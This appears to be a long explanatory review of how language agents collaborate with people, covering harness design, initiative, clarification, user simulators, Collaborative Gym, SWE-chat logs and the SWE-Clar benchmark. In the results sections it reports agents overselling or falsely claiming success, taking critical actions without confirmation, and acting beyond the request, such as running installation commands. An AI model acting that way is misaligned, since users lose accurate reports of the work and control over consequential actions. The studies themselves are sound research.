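# Agent autonomy and human control: what limits language agents that work with people

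## How a person and an agent share a task

A language agent is a program that uses a language model, a system trained to produce text, to act through tools such as web search, file editors and payment forms. It repeatedly observes the state of its task, chooses an action, carries it out and observes the result. Most research on such agents has measured how well they finish a task alone, but an agent that does this well may still work poorly with a person. In much ordinary work, the person who wants the result also holds some of the information, has preferences that the instructions leave out, or keeps the final say over some of the choices. A collaborative agent can exchange messages with that person, or wait for them, while both work on the same task.

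Suppose Ruth asks an agent to plan four days in Genoa in May for under 900 euros. She does not mention that a knee operation has left her slow on stairs, and Genoa has many steep lanes. Her employer will pay for the hotel because she is visiting a supplier on the Thursday, but only if the booking is refundable. She does not yet know whether she would rather stay in the old town or by the sea.

### The agent's loop

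A language model on its own only writes text. The program that turns this text into actions is called the harness. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) represent an agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the harness. The model interprets, reasons and proposes actions. The harness determines what the model sees, which actions are available, where the state of the work is stored and how errors are detected.

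For Ruth's trip, the harness assembles a request from its standing instructions, a description of the tools and Ruth's message, and sends it to the model. The reply contains a tool call, which is structured text specifying a flight search on certain dates. The harness checks that its permissions allow the call, runs the search and adds the result to the next request. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, calls one such round a step: one request to the model plus the tool runs that follow it. A turn runs from the message that starts the work until the harness gives control back. If the search finds no direct flight, the model's next reply might contain a call to search for trains from Milan instead, and later replies might contain calls to look up hotels and then museum opening hours. The turn ends when a reply contains no tool call and the harness shows Ruth the itinerary. It can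 also end because she presses Stop, the agent reaches a limit on steps or spending, or something breaks.

The switch from flights to trains makes this an agent. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) notes that current usage largely reserves the word for systems in which the model itself picks the actions and their order. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the sequence in advance. Even in an agent, though, the model does not have final control over which actions are carried out. Joshi treats each reply as "a request, not a decision", which the harness can carry out, refuse or put to the person first.

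This loop requires no input from Ruth after her first message. An agent working alone would fill the gaps in her request with plausible guesses, such as a cheap non-refundable room at the top of a long staircase. It would deliver a plan that she cannot use, even though it fits everything she wrote.

### Why a capable agent may still need a person

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for involving people: their latent preferences, their expertise and their need for control. Better models weaken some of these reasons much more than others.

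Ruth's knee looks like a simple omission that a longer first message would have fixed. Her choice between the old town and the sea is harder, because she has no preference to state yet. Sun, Cao and Jiang (2026), in *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, interviewed eight travellers and nine professional travel agents and traced how constraints and preferences surface and change during planning. They point out that AI planning systems often assume people can state stable goals at the start. *AcCoRD* (2026), a set of tests for agents that work with users, calls the extreme case a "triggered" preference, which forms only when the agent brings up a relevant fact. Ruth may discover that she cares about quiet once she reads that the bars under her window close at three, even though she would have had no opinion if asked about noise before that.

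*Beyond expert users* (2026) formalizes the idea. A trip has a set of features, such as location, noise and number of stairs. Ruth's ideal trip *x*\* has a preferred value φ<sub>f</sub>(*x*\*) for each feature *f*. An "expert" user has a view on every feature from the first turn. A more realistic user starts with a preference state that covers only some features, adds others as the conversation brings them up, and judges the proposed trip on the features in the final state. An agent's best strategy with an expert user is to ask all its questions at the start, because the user can answer every one. Some of those questions would come too early to be worth asking Ruth, who doesn't yet have a view on every feature.

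*Software as Content* (2026) argues that evolving preferences limit fully autonomous action no matter how capable agents become. That seems right for preferences a person hasn't formed yet, since no agent can retrieve them. The argument is less convincing for preferences the person already has but doesn't mention. For example, an agent with access to Ruth's past bookings might well work out that she avoids stairs.

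The employer's rule about refundable rooms, by contrast, is already settled, but it is in Ruth's inbox, which the agent can't access. Connecting the agent to the inbox, if Ruth is willing, would remove some of the need to ask her. Missing access also interrupts programming work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists missing passwords and access rights among the common reasons why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stops work, along with vague requests and choices between possible approaches.

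Of the reasons to involve a person in a task, control is the one that better models reduce least. Ruth may want to pick the hotel herself because she enjoys it. Her employer may also require a named member of staff to approve spending, however good the agent is at choosing hotels. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) observes that product, legal or operational decisions often determine which actions need approval.

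### What changes when the person joins

A collaborative agent runs the same loop with two more actions, sending a message and waiting. Waiting has to be a separate action because the loop otherwise goes straight to the next step. If the agent asks Ruth whether stairs are a problem but books the room before she replies, her answer can't inform the choice of room.

The other change is that Ruth and the agent now have a shared workspace, meaning the files, documents or data that both can see and change. Here it is the itinerary. Other things stay private to one side, such as the agent's raw search results or Ruth's calendar. When an agent works on a document alone, the document normally stays as the agent's last edit left it, but a shared itinerary can change between two of the agent's steps. Ruth can see a change by looking at the screen, while the agent needs a notification, because the model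 receives a change only if the harness puts it into the next request.

Taking turns is the simplest way for a person and an agent to coordinate. Ruth writes, the agent works until it is done, and Ruth reads the result and writes again. Only one of them changes anything at a time, so neither acts on outdated information. This delays corrections, though. If the agent misreads the dates in its first step, Ruth finds out only after it has planned all four days around them.

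Simultaneous work lets Ruth step in earlier, but it raises questions that don't come up when she and the agent take turns. Suppose she types "no flights before eight" while the agent is comparing hotels. Joshi describes three things a harness can do with the message. It can hold the message until the next turn, which delays it, or add it to the running turn at the next step. If the turn is just closing, it can also refuse the message and leave Ruth to send it again. Joshi also defines what a stop does: once the harness accepts one, no new tool starts and no new request goes to the model. Killing a tool that is already running may lose half-finished work, while letting it run is acceptable only if the model is later told about it. Neither option reverses a payment that has already gone through.

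Edits are harder for an agent to handle than messages because they come without an explanation. If Ruth deletes the cathedral from Tuesday's plan, she may dislike churches and want Wednesday's removed too, she may have taken over Tuesday herself and want the agent to leave it alone, or she may be trying something out and intend to put it back. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) watched professional designers share a drawing canvas with an agent. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, they describe how a user's edit can change what the agent should do next, and how the agent's progress can change what the user intends. The first version of their agent sometimes misread or reversed the designers' edits, and the designers became reluctant to step in.

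An agent working with a person needs situational awareness, which here means a correct, current picture of the task, the workspace, the conversation and the partner. The term comes from the study of pilots and other operators, where it covers perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. AI safety researchers use the term differently, for a model's knowledge that it is an AI or that someone is testing it.

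### Who acts, who leads and who decides

An agent's capability is what it can do, and its autonomy is how far it acts without a person's involvement. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability, although people often assume that one rises with the other. They sort agents into levels by the role left to the user. Without changing the model or the tools, a developer could make the agent that plans Ruth's trip consult her before every search, or let it book the whole journey without involving her. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has little capability and a great deal of autonomy.

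In *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* (1997), Chu-Carroll and Brown studied conversations in which two parties made a plan together, and distinguished two kinds of initiative. A speaker has the task initiative when they propose what to do, and the dialogue initiative when they take the lead in establishing what both sides believe. Suppose Ruth suggests a hotel and the agent replies that it is at the top of two hundred steps. The agent has taken only the dialogue initiative, because it has corrected a shared belief but left the plan to her. If it adds that she should take the hotel by the harbour, it has taken the task initiative too. A speaker who takes the task initiative always takes the dialogue initiative as well, because a proposal is an attempt to reach a shared belief about what to do.

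Decision authority is the right to settle the matter, and neither kind of initiative includes it. The agent may propose every hotel on the list while Ruth says nothing, and the choice can still be entirely hers. Authority can also change hands without anyone intending it. *Designing for Doubt* points out that an agent which fills a missing field with a guess or a default has made an implicit decision on the user's behalf. If Ruth's request doesn't mention refunds and the agent picks the non-refundable rate, it has made a decision that nobody gave it. A further kind of authority is the right to change who decides what. Ruth can tell the agent to book any train under 40 euros without asking. The agent can suggest such a rule, but if it could adopt the rule on its own, she would have little real authority over the other decisions.

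### Asking and handing over

When an agent should not guess at a choice, it can ask the person for missing information and keep the task (clarification), or hand over the decision (deferral). *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the two by control, which the agent keeps when it clarifies and gives to another decision-maker when it defers.

The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), which proposes a set of standard messages for agents and people at work, gives one example of an agent asking for help and one of an agent handing off a case. In the first, a customer with two open orders writes in to cancel one of them, and the support agent cannot tell which. It sends a colleague a short question with fixed options and a default in case no answer arrives in time, and then finishes the job. In the second, the agent has low confidence and conflicting evidence,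 so it declares that it will not answer, and the system passes the case to the appropriate person or group.

The wording of a question does not always show whether the agent is collecting a fact or deferring a decision. After asking "Do you need a refundable rate?", the agent still chooses the room, but when it asks "Harbour or old town?", Ruth makes the decision by answering. A request for approval is also a deferral, though a narrow one, because the agent has already done the work and picked a candidate, and Ruth decides only whether to pay. *Designing for Doubt* recommends that such a request name the specific action and its key details, so that she authorises something concrete instead of clicking through a vague warning.

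### Simulated users

Experiments on shared work need someone to play Ruth's role. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) explains that recruiting people for every test is expensive and makes comparisons hard to repeat. Researchers therefore often use a user simulator, a language model that plays the human partner.

*UserBench* (2025) tests agents on travel planning with a simulated user. Each case has a trip, a set of hidden preferences and a database of options. The agent starts with only an outline of the trip, while the simulator has the full list of preferences. The simulator reveals a preference when the agent asks about a relevant aspect, or after a set number of turns without progress, and it phrases the preference indirectly. A simulated traveler might say, for example, that her surgeon would not approve of a fourth-floor walk-up. The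 set-up is repeatable and suits narrow questions, such as whether the agent asks about stairs and whether the itinerary reflects the answer.

But this simulated Ruth has a complete set of preferences from the start and only has to reveal them, so she cannot stand in for someone who is still making up her mind. Simulators also behave differently from people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in a customer-service test that normally uses a simulator. The simulators were more cooperative and more alike than these people, gave their information earlier, and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake. This makes the agent's job easier than it would be with the public.

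Many simulators also judge the result, and Zhou, Hsu and colleagues warn that a simulated user may sound convincing while approving broken work. They ask a simulator to preserve a real person's goals, constraints and character, and to apply that person's standards to whatever the agent produces. A recording of the original conversation cannot supply the right replies, because a new agent will do different things and the user must respond to them. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept the agent fixed, changed only the model playing the user, and found that the agent's measured performance changed. A score from such a test therefore depends on both the agent and the simulator. Researchers still have to find out from people how many questions Ruth would put up with, or whether she would trust the agent with her card.

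## What goes wrong when people and agents work together

Two large sets of records show what happens when people share tasks with agents. Shao and colleagues ran controlled sessions with 2024 models in Collaborative Gym, a system they built. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026; last updated September 2026) contains logs of everyday programming work. The controlled sessions allow a comparison between an agent that talks to its user and one that works alone, but the models are long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The logs cover far more recent agents but are weaker evidence about causes, because the users chose their own tasks and agents.

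### How Collaborative Gym works

Collaborative Gym puts a person and an agent in one task environment. Each action has a label showing who took it, so both can search, edit and run code with the same tools. The environment carries out the action, then returns the new state and a flag that marks the change as private or shared.

Neither party has to take turns. Both can send a message or wait at any point, and either can send several messages in a row without a reply. Four kinds of event trigger a notification from the environment:

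- A change to the shared workspace notifies everyone.
- A private change notifies only the party it concerns.
- A new message notifies its recipients.
- A long enough silence notifies everyone, which gives a waiting agent the chance to start again.

Shao and colleagues chose three tasks in which the person has something to contribute. In travel planning, the person has preferences they haven't stated. In writing a paper's related-work section, which compares the paper with earlier studies, the person knows the field. In analyzing data tables, the person knows what the data mean, while the agent is usually better at code and statistics.

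They then compared three agent designs. The autonomous agent has only the task's tools. The messaging agent is identical except that it can also send messages and wait. In early trials, models rarely used these two extra actions and often neglected their partner, so the researchers built a third agent with a step they call situational planning. At each notification, this agent first chooses whether to act on the task, send a message or do nothing, and then writes out the action or message. The researchers instruct it to wait after asking a question, to avoid flooding the chat, and not to ask the person to debug its code.

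Each design ran on four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. In the simulated condition, GPT-4o also played the person, across 102 trips, 100 related-work sections and 110 data analyses. It had information the agent couldn't see, such as a budget limit, and could answer questions, give feedback, work on the task itself, do nothing or end the session.

The real condition involved 99 people and 150 sessions, 50 for each task. The researchers looked for participants with relevant expertise or a current need for the task, and gave them live tools such as Google Maps. Everyone worked with the same agent, the GPT-4o version with situational planning, so the evidence for how much the planning step contributed comes only from simulation.

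### Better results, but fewer finished tasks

Real users judged the human-agent teams' results better than the autonomous agent's in 86% of comparisons for travel planning, 66% for related work and 74% for data analysis. With 50 comparisons per task, the margin of error is wide. If the sessions are treated as independent, the 33 wins out of 50 for related work are compatible with a true rate of about 52% to 78%.

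The autonomous agent also received only the user's opening request. In Ruth's case, the experiment would compare a plan made after she mentioned her knee with one made before. Getting this information is a real benefit of working together, but the experiment does not show how much of it a longer opening request would have supplied.

People's satisfaction with the process varied across tasks more than you would expect from the win rates. On a five-point scale, they rated data analysis 4.06, travel planning 3.78 and related work 3.06, which is close to neutral. People planning trips mostly made small changes to a good first draft. Researchers writing about earlier studies often had to direct the agent step by step, because it was poor at finding and organising the relevant papers.

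The simulated sessions show a drawback that the win rates don't capture. The agent could take up to 30 actions, and a task counted as delivered if the shared editor contained anything at the end. Only delivered work received a quality score, from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for GPT-4o. Each cell multiplies the share of tasks delivered by the average score of the delivered work, which gives the average score across all tasks if undelivered ones count as zero.

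| GPT-4o agent | Travel planning | Related work | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 87.3% × 0.591 = 0.52 | 96.0% × 0.583 = 0.56 | 99.1% × 0.408 = 0.40 |
| Messaging | 74.5% × 0.641 = 0.48 | 98.0% × 0.588 = 0.58 | 92.7% × 0.311 = 0.29 |
| Messaging with situational planning | 73.5% × 0.667 = 0.49 | 97.0% × 0.658 = 0.64 | 89.1% × 0.434 = 0.39 |

A data analysis scored 1 if its conclusion matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, so the autonomous agent was right in about 41% of the analyses it delivered. Letting it send messages and wait, with no other change, lowered that to 31%. Shao and colleagues observed that messaging agents on this task tended to keep running code without telling the person anything or responding to what the person said. Adding the situational planning step raised the score to about 43%, a statistically significant improvement on the autonomous agent.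 All three agents used the same model, so the plain messaging agent did worse at least partly because it chose poorly between actions it already had.

However, the improvement to 0.434 covers only delivered work. The planning agent delivered fewer analyses, and when the missing ones count as zero, it scores 0.39, slightly below the autonomous agent's 0.40. By the same calculation, the planning agent scores higher in five of the twelve combinations of model and task, and in none of the four for data analysis. Part of the apparent gain in quality could also come from teams failing to deliver the hardest tasks, which would remove those tasks from the average.

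Shao and colleagues attribute the lower delivery rates to poor communication and coordination, which left some teams unfinished when they reached the step limit. That explanation fits Llama 3.1 70B, whose messaging agent used all 30 actions in 60% of travel sessions, better than it fits GPT-4o, whose messaging agent did so in 1%. About a quarter of GPT-4o's travel sessions still ended with nothing in the editor.

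### The failures behind the scores

Three of the researchers read 150 real and 150 simulated sessions and marked each against a checklist of 26 failures in five groups. One session could contain failures of several kinds.

| Group | Real sessions | Simulated sessions | Most frequent failure in real sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 65% | 80% | No progress updates or notice of completion (33%) |
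| Situational awareness | 40% | 47% | Critical actions without prior confirmation (18%) |
| Planning | 39% | 43% | Repeated or omitted actions (27%) |
| Environment awareness | 28% | 13% | Not noticing that a request needs outside data or tools (15%) |
| Personalization | 16% | 11% | Rigid templates that do not adapt to the user (7%) |

In one session, the agent did not tell its partner what it was doing or when it had finished, and the summaries it did send were wrong, so the person could no longer tell what state the work was in. Such communication failures were more common than failures to ask. The researchers found that agents acted without first announcing or confirming the action in 29% of real sessions, and left an unclear request unclarified in 11%.

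In one example from the situational awareness group, an agent's data analysis code kept producing the same errors. The agent did not recognize when to ask for help, and it did not use the person's suggestions, so it got stuck in a loop even though the conversation already contained information that could have ended it.

Planning failures are errors in how the agent handles a request. Suppose Ruth asks to move a museum visit from Wednesday to Friday. The agent might agree and then change nothing, which counts on the checklist as acknowledging a task without executing it (10% of real sessions). Or it might add the visit to Friday without removing it from Wednesday. Shao and colleagues link such problems to long sessions and to plans that must change each time the person contributes something.

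They attribute each type of failure to the model, to the scaffolding (roughly, the harness) or to both. They attribute the communication and situational awareness cases above mainly to the models. Personalization failures came partly from the scaffolding, because the agents could not carry a user's preferences from one session to the next, and a stronger model would not have changed that.

Changes outside the agent can also remedy some failures. If the interface displays each action as it happens, the person can follow the work even when the agent sends no updates. The researchers still counted silent work as a failure because they wanted to assess the agents, not the interface.

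Agents showed some weaknesses more often with real users than with simulated ones. They took critical actions without confirmation in 18% of real sessions, compared with 8% of simulated ones. They failed to check whether a request was feasible in 13% of real sessions, compared with 3% of simulated ones, and missed implicit cues in 12%, compared with 5%. Simulated requests that are explicit and always feasible would produce a difference in this direction.

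### Measuring who takes the initiative

Shao and colleagues also wanted to measure how evenly a team shares the lead. They took Chu-Carroll and Brown's definitions of task and dialogue initiative and had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, judge whether each message showed either kind. From these judgments they calculated initiative entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>N</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>

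Here *N* is the number of parties and *p*<sub>i</sub> is party *i*'s share of the messages that show initiative. If any party has a share of zero, the researchers set *H* to 0. With two parties, the logarithm has base 2, and *H* ranges from 0, when one side always leads, to 1, when both lead equally often.

In one session a user planned a week in London. Eleven messages showed initiative, five from the agent and six from the user:

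*H* = −(5/11) log<sub>2</sub>(5/11) − (6/11) log<sub>2</sub>(6/11) ≈ 0.517 + 0.477 = 0.994

The division was almost perfectly even. A session with one such message from the agent and three from the user scores 0.811, so the measure falls slowly at first as the division becomes less even.

The London conversation also shows how easily the entropy can be misleading. Two of the agent's five messages were nearly identical announcements that it had drafted an itinerary. Without the repeat, the shares would be 4/10 and 6/10 and the entropy 0.971, so the redundant message made the collaboration look more balanced. The measure also covers only messages, so a user who rewrites half the itinerary without writing in the chat is counted as showing no initiative.

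A session about birth rates during the pandemic was at the other extreme, with an entropy of 0. The agent asked all the leading questions and the user only answered them. Some answers were useful, such as the instruction to remove rows with non-numeric values, but the agent also had to ask twice which demographic factors the user cared about. An entropy of 0 does not show whether the user was content to be led or had no chance to take the lead.

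Initiative is also difficult to judge. To check the model's labels, two people judged a sample of 60 cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.425 between the model and each person. A related statistic for all three judges together was 0.310. The researchers call this agreement moderate. It is enough for comparing large groups of sessions, but too low to rely heavily on the score of any single conversation.

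A more even split did not go with greater satisfaction across the three tasks in the real condition. Travel planning had the highest average entropy, 0.88, but people were more satisfied with data analysis, where entropy averaged 0.74. The related-work task had the lowest entropy and the lowest satisfaction. People may want different amounts of leadership from an agent in different kinds of work.

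### Does taking turns help or hurt?

Shao and colleagues tested whether working without turns was an improvement. Participants did one session with enforced turns and a matched session without them. They rated the result and their satisfaction after each session, and at the end they said which version they preferred and why.

Every participant used the turn-taking version first. Any advantage for the version without turns could therefore come from having practised with the agent and learned what it could do, or from remembering that version better when choosing between the two. Fatigue could have had the opposite effect. Giving half the participants the versions in reverse order would have separated these effects from the effect of turn-taking. Without that, the comparison is weak evidence about which arrangement people work better with.

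### A later test with experienced workers

Collaborative Gym's tasks were also simpler than most paid work, as Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *CollabSkill*, a follow-up with newer agents. They recruited 93 US workers, with an average of 9.6 years' experience, and gave them tasks from their own occupations. The workers produced spreadsheets, slide decks and other documents in 386 sessions, each with a randomly assigned agent.

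To separate a good agent from a good user, the researchers treated each session's score *y* as a sum:

*y* = *s*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>H</sub> + ε

Each score is modeled as the sum of the agent's skill, the human's skill and random noise. If a worker does well with every agent, the model attributes the high scores to the worker's skill. It attributes them to the agent's skill if they are high even after adjusting for who used it. The model assumes that an agent helps everyone equally, so it would not show that an agent works well for experts but confuses beginners.

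OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, did better than Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, when the agents worked alone, but Claude Code did better when they worked with people. Claude Cowork, which uses the same model and implementation as Claude Code but has a graphical interface for non-programmers, ranked higher still. As with the 2024 models, how well an agent worked alone did not reliably predict how well it worked with people, and the interface accounted for part of the difference.

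### Coding sessions in everyday use

*SWE-chat* records how developers work with coding agents on tasks that no researcher set. Its logs come from people who installed an Entire.io tool that saves their agent sessions and links each session to the code it produced. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects, and over 229,000 user messages. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and most of the rest used one of seven other agents, including Codex and Cursor.

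The developers chose to install a new tool and publish their logs, so they are early adopters, and none of the work comes from private company code. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own project. The logs also miss many failures, because a session is archived only if the developer saves some work at the end. A language model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were abandoned and unrecorded, and these scored zero, the overall average would be 58.6.

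They divide the sessions by who wrote the code that the developer finally committed, meaning saved to the project's history:

- In 25.0% of sessions the person wrote all of it, and used the agent for other things such as explaining existing code.
- In 33.9% both wrote some.
- In 41.1% the agent wrote at least 99%, which the researchers call vibe coding.

The share of vibe coding rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months, but many developers still supervised closely.

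### How often developers push back

In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back on its work afterwards in 45.7%, which together make up about half of all turns. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, a much lower share than Anthropic found in its own usage study. Pushback was about as common in vibe coding, where the agent writes all the code, as in the other modes.

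The 45.7% figure measures pushback, which the researchers define as corrections, rejections and reports that something does not work. Corrections include cases where the user changes the requirements, for example by deciding to skip the tests after all. In those cases the agent may have done exactly what the user originally asked, so the figure is not an error rate.

The labels are also uncertain. A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, assigned them after reading the conversation up to each message. On 100 messages that people had labelled, it correctly separated pushback from other messages 79% of the time. Two human annotators agreed on 94% of a similar sample, so the category is fairly clear and most of the uncertainty comes from the model. A larger model reached 83% but cost too much to run on the whole archive.

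The rate depended heavily on the type of work. Messages about the visual interface of an application drew pushback 74% of the time, possibly because people often discover what they want from a screen only when they see it. Debugging of version-control records also reached 74%, but most of those messages came from Entire.io's own project, so one team's habits may explain that figure.

Users who interrupted often did so just as the agent finished planning. A request to leave planning mode and start work was the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns, although such requests make up only 0.1% of all its actions. Many users seem to have read the plan and redirected the agent before it changed any code. Stepping in at that point takes little effort because there is nothing yet to undo.

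### How much of the code survives

Baumann and colleagues replayed every edit in the logs to see what happened to the agents' code. Of all the lines that agents wrote, 59.4% were committed. That figure counts lines that an agent later replaced as wasted effort, and without those lines, people kept 65.4%. The largest loss was code that people decided not to commit, about 30% of everything the agents wrote.

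Some discarded code could have returned in another form, for instance if the developer rewrote it in a different file. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand and found no trace of the code in the commit in 92 of them, so such cases affect the estimate only slightly.

The share of agent code that reached a commit rose from 44.3% in the first version of the archive, from April 2026, to 59.4%. Better agents may explain some of the rise. But over the same period the number of projects more than tripled and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%, so the two figures cover different groups of users and mixes of agents.

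Vibe coders kept 65.0% of the agent's code, compared with 55.9% for people who shared the writing with the agent. Either the vibe coders' agents wrote more suitable code, or the vibe coders examined it less carefully. These percentages measure how much code people accepted, which can include bad code.

### Cost and security

Vibe coding cost the most per line, with a median of $2.71 per 100 committed lines, compared with $0.92 when the person and the agent shared the writing and $1.33 when the person wrote everything. It also took longer than shared writing, with a median of 10.7 minutes per 100 lines compared with 5.5. The difference in cost remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of request and project.

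Some of this gap arises because they divide the cost of running the agent by all the committed lines, including those the person typed. If a developer writes half the code by hand, the shared session looks cheap because the agent's cost is spread over twice as many lines as it wrote. The time figures also leave out the developer's work outside the session. The comparison therefore does not show that sharing the writing saves money once the developer's time is counted as a cost.

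To measure security, the researchers ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns associated with known weaknesses, before and after each commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 findings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for shared writing and 0.12 for code that people wrote themselves. Commits in all three modes also fixed some weaknesses, but fewer than they introduced.

Each finding is a warning about code that an attacker may not be able to exploit. A third of the new findings came from one rule about build scripts that refer to outside components by a label whose contents can change. The number of lines also differs greatly between the modes. The overall rate was 0.13, barely above the rate for human-written commits, so those commits must have supplied most of the lines. If some of them include large blocks of imported text or data, the extra lines would bring few warnings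 and make human code look safer than it is. Still, a nearly fourfold gap is large enough to justify more careful review of code that an agent wrote alone.

### Which older failures remain

Several failures from the Collaborative Gym checklist reappear in the 2026 sessions. In one session, the agent kept adjusting the wrong setting of an animation despite the user's repeated corrections, much like the 2024 agent that looped through the same code errors. In another, the agent said it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that it was still broken. A third user asked for a change to a project's introductory file, and the agent began running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

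Baumann and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their categories and did not apply the older checklist to the whole archive, so the cases show that such failures still happen but not whether they have become rarer since 2024. They also report that the research organisation Transluce found one of these failures, agents overselling the success of their work, in 1.8% of the *SWE-chat* sessions it examined.

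The low rate of clarifying questions is harder to interpret. Baumann and colleagues take this as a sign that agents are gaining autonomy faster than they are learning when to seek guidance, which leaves users to correct them. Some corrections do supply information that the agent could have asked for, such as which of two approaches the user prefers. But asking first would not have prevented an ordinary bug or revealed that the user would later change their mind. The pushback categories do not separate the corrections that a question could have prevented from the rest. The median turn also lasted only about 20 seconds, and after so little work a user may find it easier to correct a wrong guess than to answer a question.

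## Communication: learning what is wanted and reporting what was done

An agent that shares a task with a person needs to learn what the person wants and report what it did. Communication errors were the most common type of error in the Collaborative Gym sessions, and newer tests show in more detail where communication fails.

To act on what a person wants, an agent has to ask about it, understand the answer and use it. If Ruth's agent never asks about walking, her knee doesn't come up. If it does ask, and she says that she is slow on stairs, it may look for a hotel with a lift and overlook the two hundred steps to the front door. Or it may understand her and then search for hotels without using what she said. Ruth gets an unsuitable hotel in all three cases, so a test that scores only the itinerary cannot show which step failed.

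### Scoring understanding and delivery separately

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a benchmark that scores what an agent understood separately from what it delivered. It is based on 100 software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra read the original requests and the conversations between clients and freelancers, and picked out 512 requirements that mattered for delivery. Each requirement has a question with a reference answer, and a set of tests that run the finished software. For a booking system, the question might be which cancellations qualify for a refund, and the tests would submit approved and unapproved cancellations and check what the program does.

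The coding agent begins with an incomplete request and a workspace containing some of the relevant files. It can inspect the files and question a simulated client for as many rounds as it likes, but it cannot write code yet. When it ends the conversation, the researchers save everything it has learned and start two separate runs from that point. In one, the agent builds the software without further help, and in the other, it answers questions about the requirements. The runs are separate because a question about refunds, for example, could alert the agent to a rule it had missed before it built the software.

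The clarification score measures understanding. A correct answer earns 1, an incomplete one 0.5, and a wrong or empty one 0. The implementation score is the percentage of jobs on which the software passes every test.

| Model | Clarification score | Jobs delivered | Individual requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.5% | 67% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.0% | 63% | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.3% | 60% | 86.7% |
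| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.1% | 57% | 84.4% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 81.3% | 55% | 85.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 76.8% | 54% | 82.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 76.9% | 49% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.8% | 49% | 82.7% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 73.2% | 39% | 77.8% |

With 100 jobs, the ranking of the leading models is uncertain. The 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra's implementation score runs from 58% to 76%, and Claude Opus 5's runs from 53% to 72%.

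GPT-6 Astra met 88.5% of the requirements but completed only 67% of the jobs, because a job fails if any requirement is unmet. If each job had five requirements that failed independently, about 54% of jobs would pass (0.885<sup>5</sup>). The actual figure is higher, so the failures are concentrated in certain jobs.

### Missing information and coding skill

To measure how much the conversation helped, Li and colleagues ran two of the cheaper models under three conditions. GPT-5.6 Luna delivered 6% of the jobs when it could not talk to the client, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it received the complete requirements at the start. GLM-5.3 Flash delivered 5%, 39% and 71% under the same conditions.

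Luna completed 6 of the 100 jobs with no conversation, 49 when it could ask questions, and 75 with complete information. Asking questions therefore closed 62% of the gap between no conversation and complete information. Of the 51 failures that remained when Luna could ask questions, about half were due to missing information (26) and half to limited coding skill (25). The split was similar for GLM-5.3 Flash, at 32 and 29. A stronger coder such as GPT-6 Astra might have a different balance, but the researchers did not run it under all three conditions.

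An agent that doesn't ask questions would probably serve a real client better than the 6% suggests. The tests can run the software only if it uses the agreed commands, inputs and outputs, and the agent has to get many of these details from the client. A program that worked correctly but used different field names would fail the tests, although some clients would accept it.

### Why questions miss requirements

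The agents could ask unlimited questions but usually stopped early. By the end, the client had fully stated, on average, only 34% to 54% of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model. The agents could work out some of the others from the files, which helps explain why their clarification scores are higher than these percentages.

The client, played by GPT-5.6 Luna, was also less forthcoming than many real clients would be. It had the complete requirements but was instructed to answer specific questions and volunteer little else. If an agent asked for the whole specification, the client asked it to choose a topic first.

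In other respects the simulated client was easier than a real one. It knew every requirement and never changed its mind. A second copy of Luna also reviewed each reply before the agent saw it, a check that a human client's answers don't get. It sent back 561 of 4,418 replies for revision. More than half of those contained an error, and the review corrected most of those errors. The coding agents also had explicit instructions to look for unclear points and ask about them, so the scores don't show whether they would ask on their own.

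Some gaps in an instruction are harder to notice than others. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made 750 short programming problems ambiguous by removing the goal, removing a technical condition, or replacing a precise term with a vague one such as "clean up". GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 89% of the clear versions but only 9% of the ambiguous ones when it had to guess. It did worst on vague terms, solving 6.7%, compared with 9.8% for missing goals and 10.4% for missing conditions. The differences are small, but a plausible reason for them is that "clean up the list" reads like a complete request, while a missing condition leaves a gap in the instruction.

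The same test measured how eleven coding agents, most of them from 2025, questioned a scripted user. The coding tools Aider and Codex, both running GPT-5, raised similar shares of the missing conditions in their first reply (59% and 56%), but in a separate run with a full conversation, Aider clarified only 40% of them and Codex 75%. Since both used the same model, the software around it may account for much of the difference.

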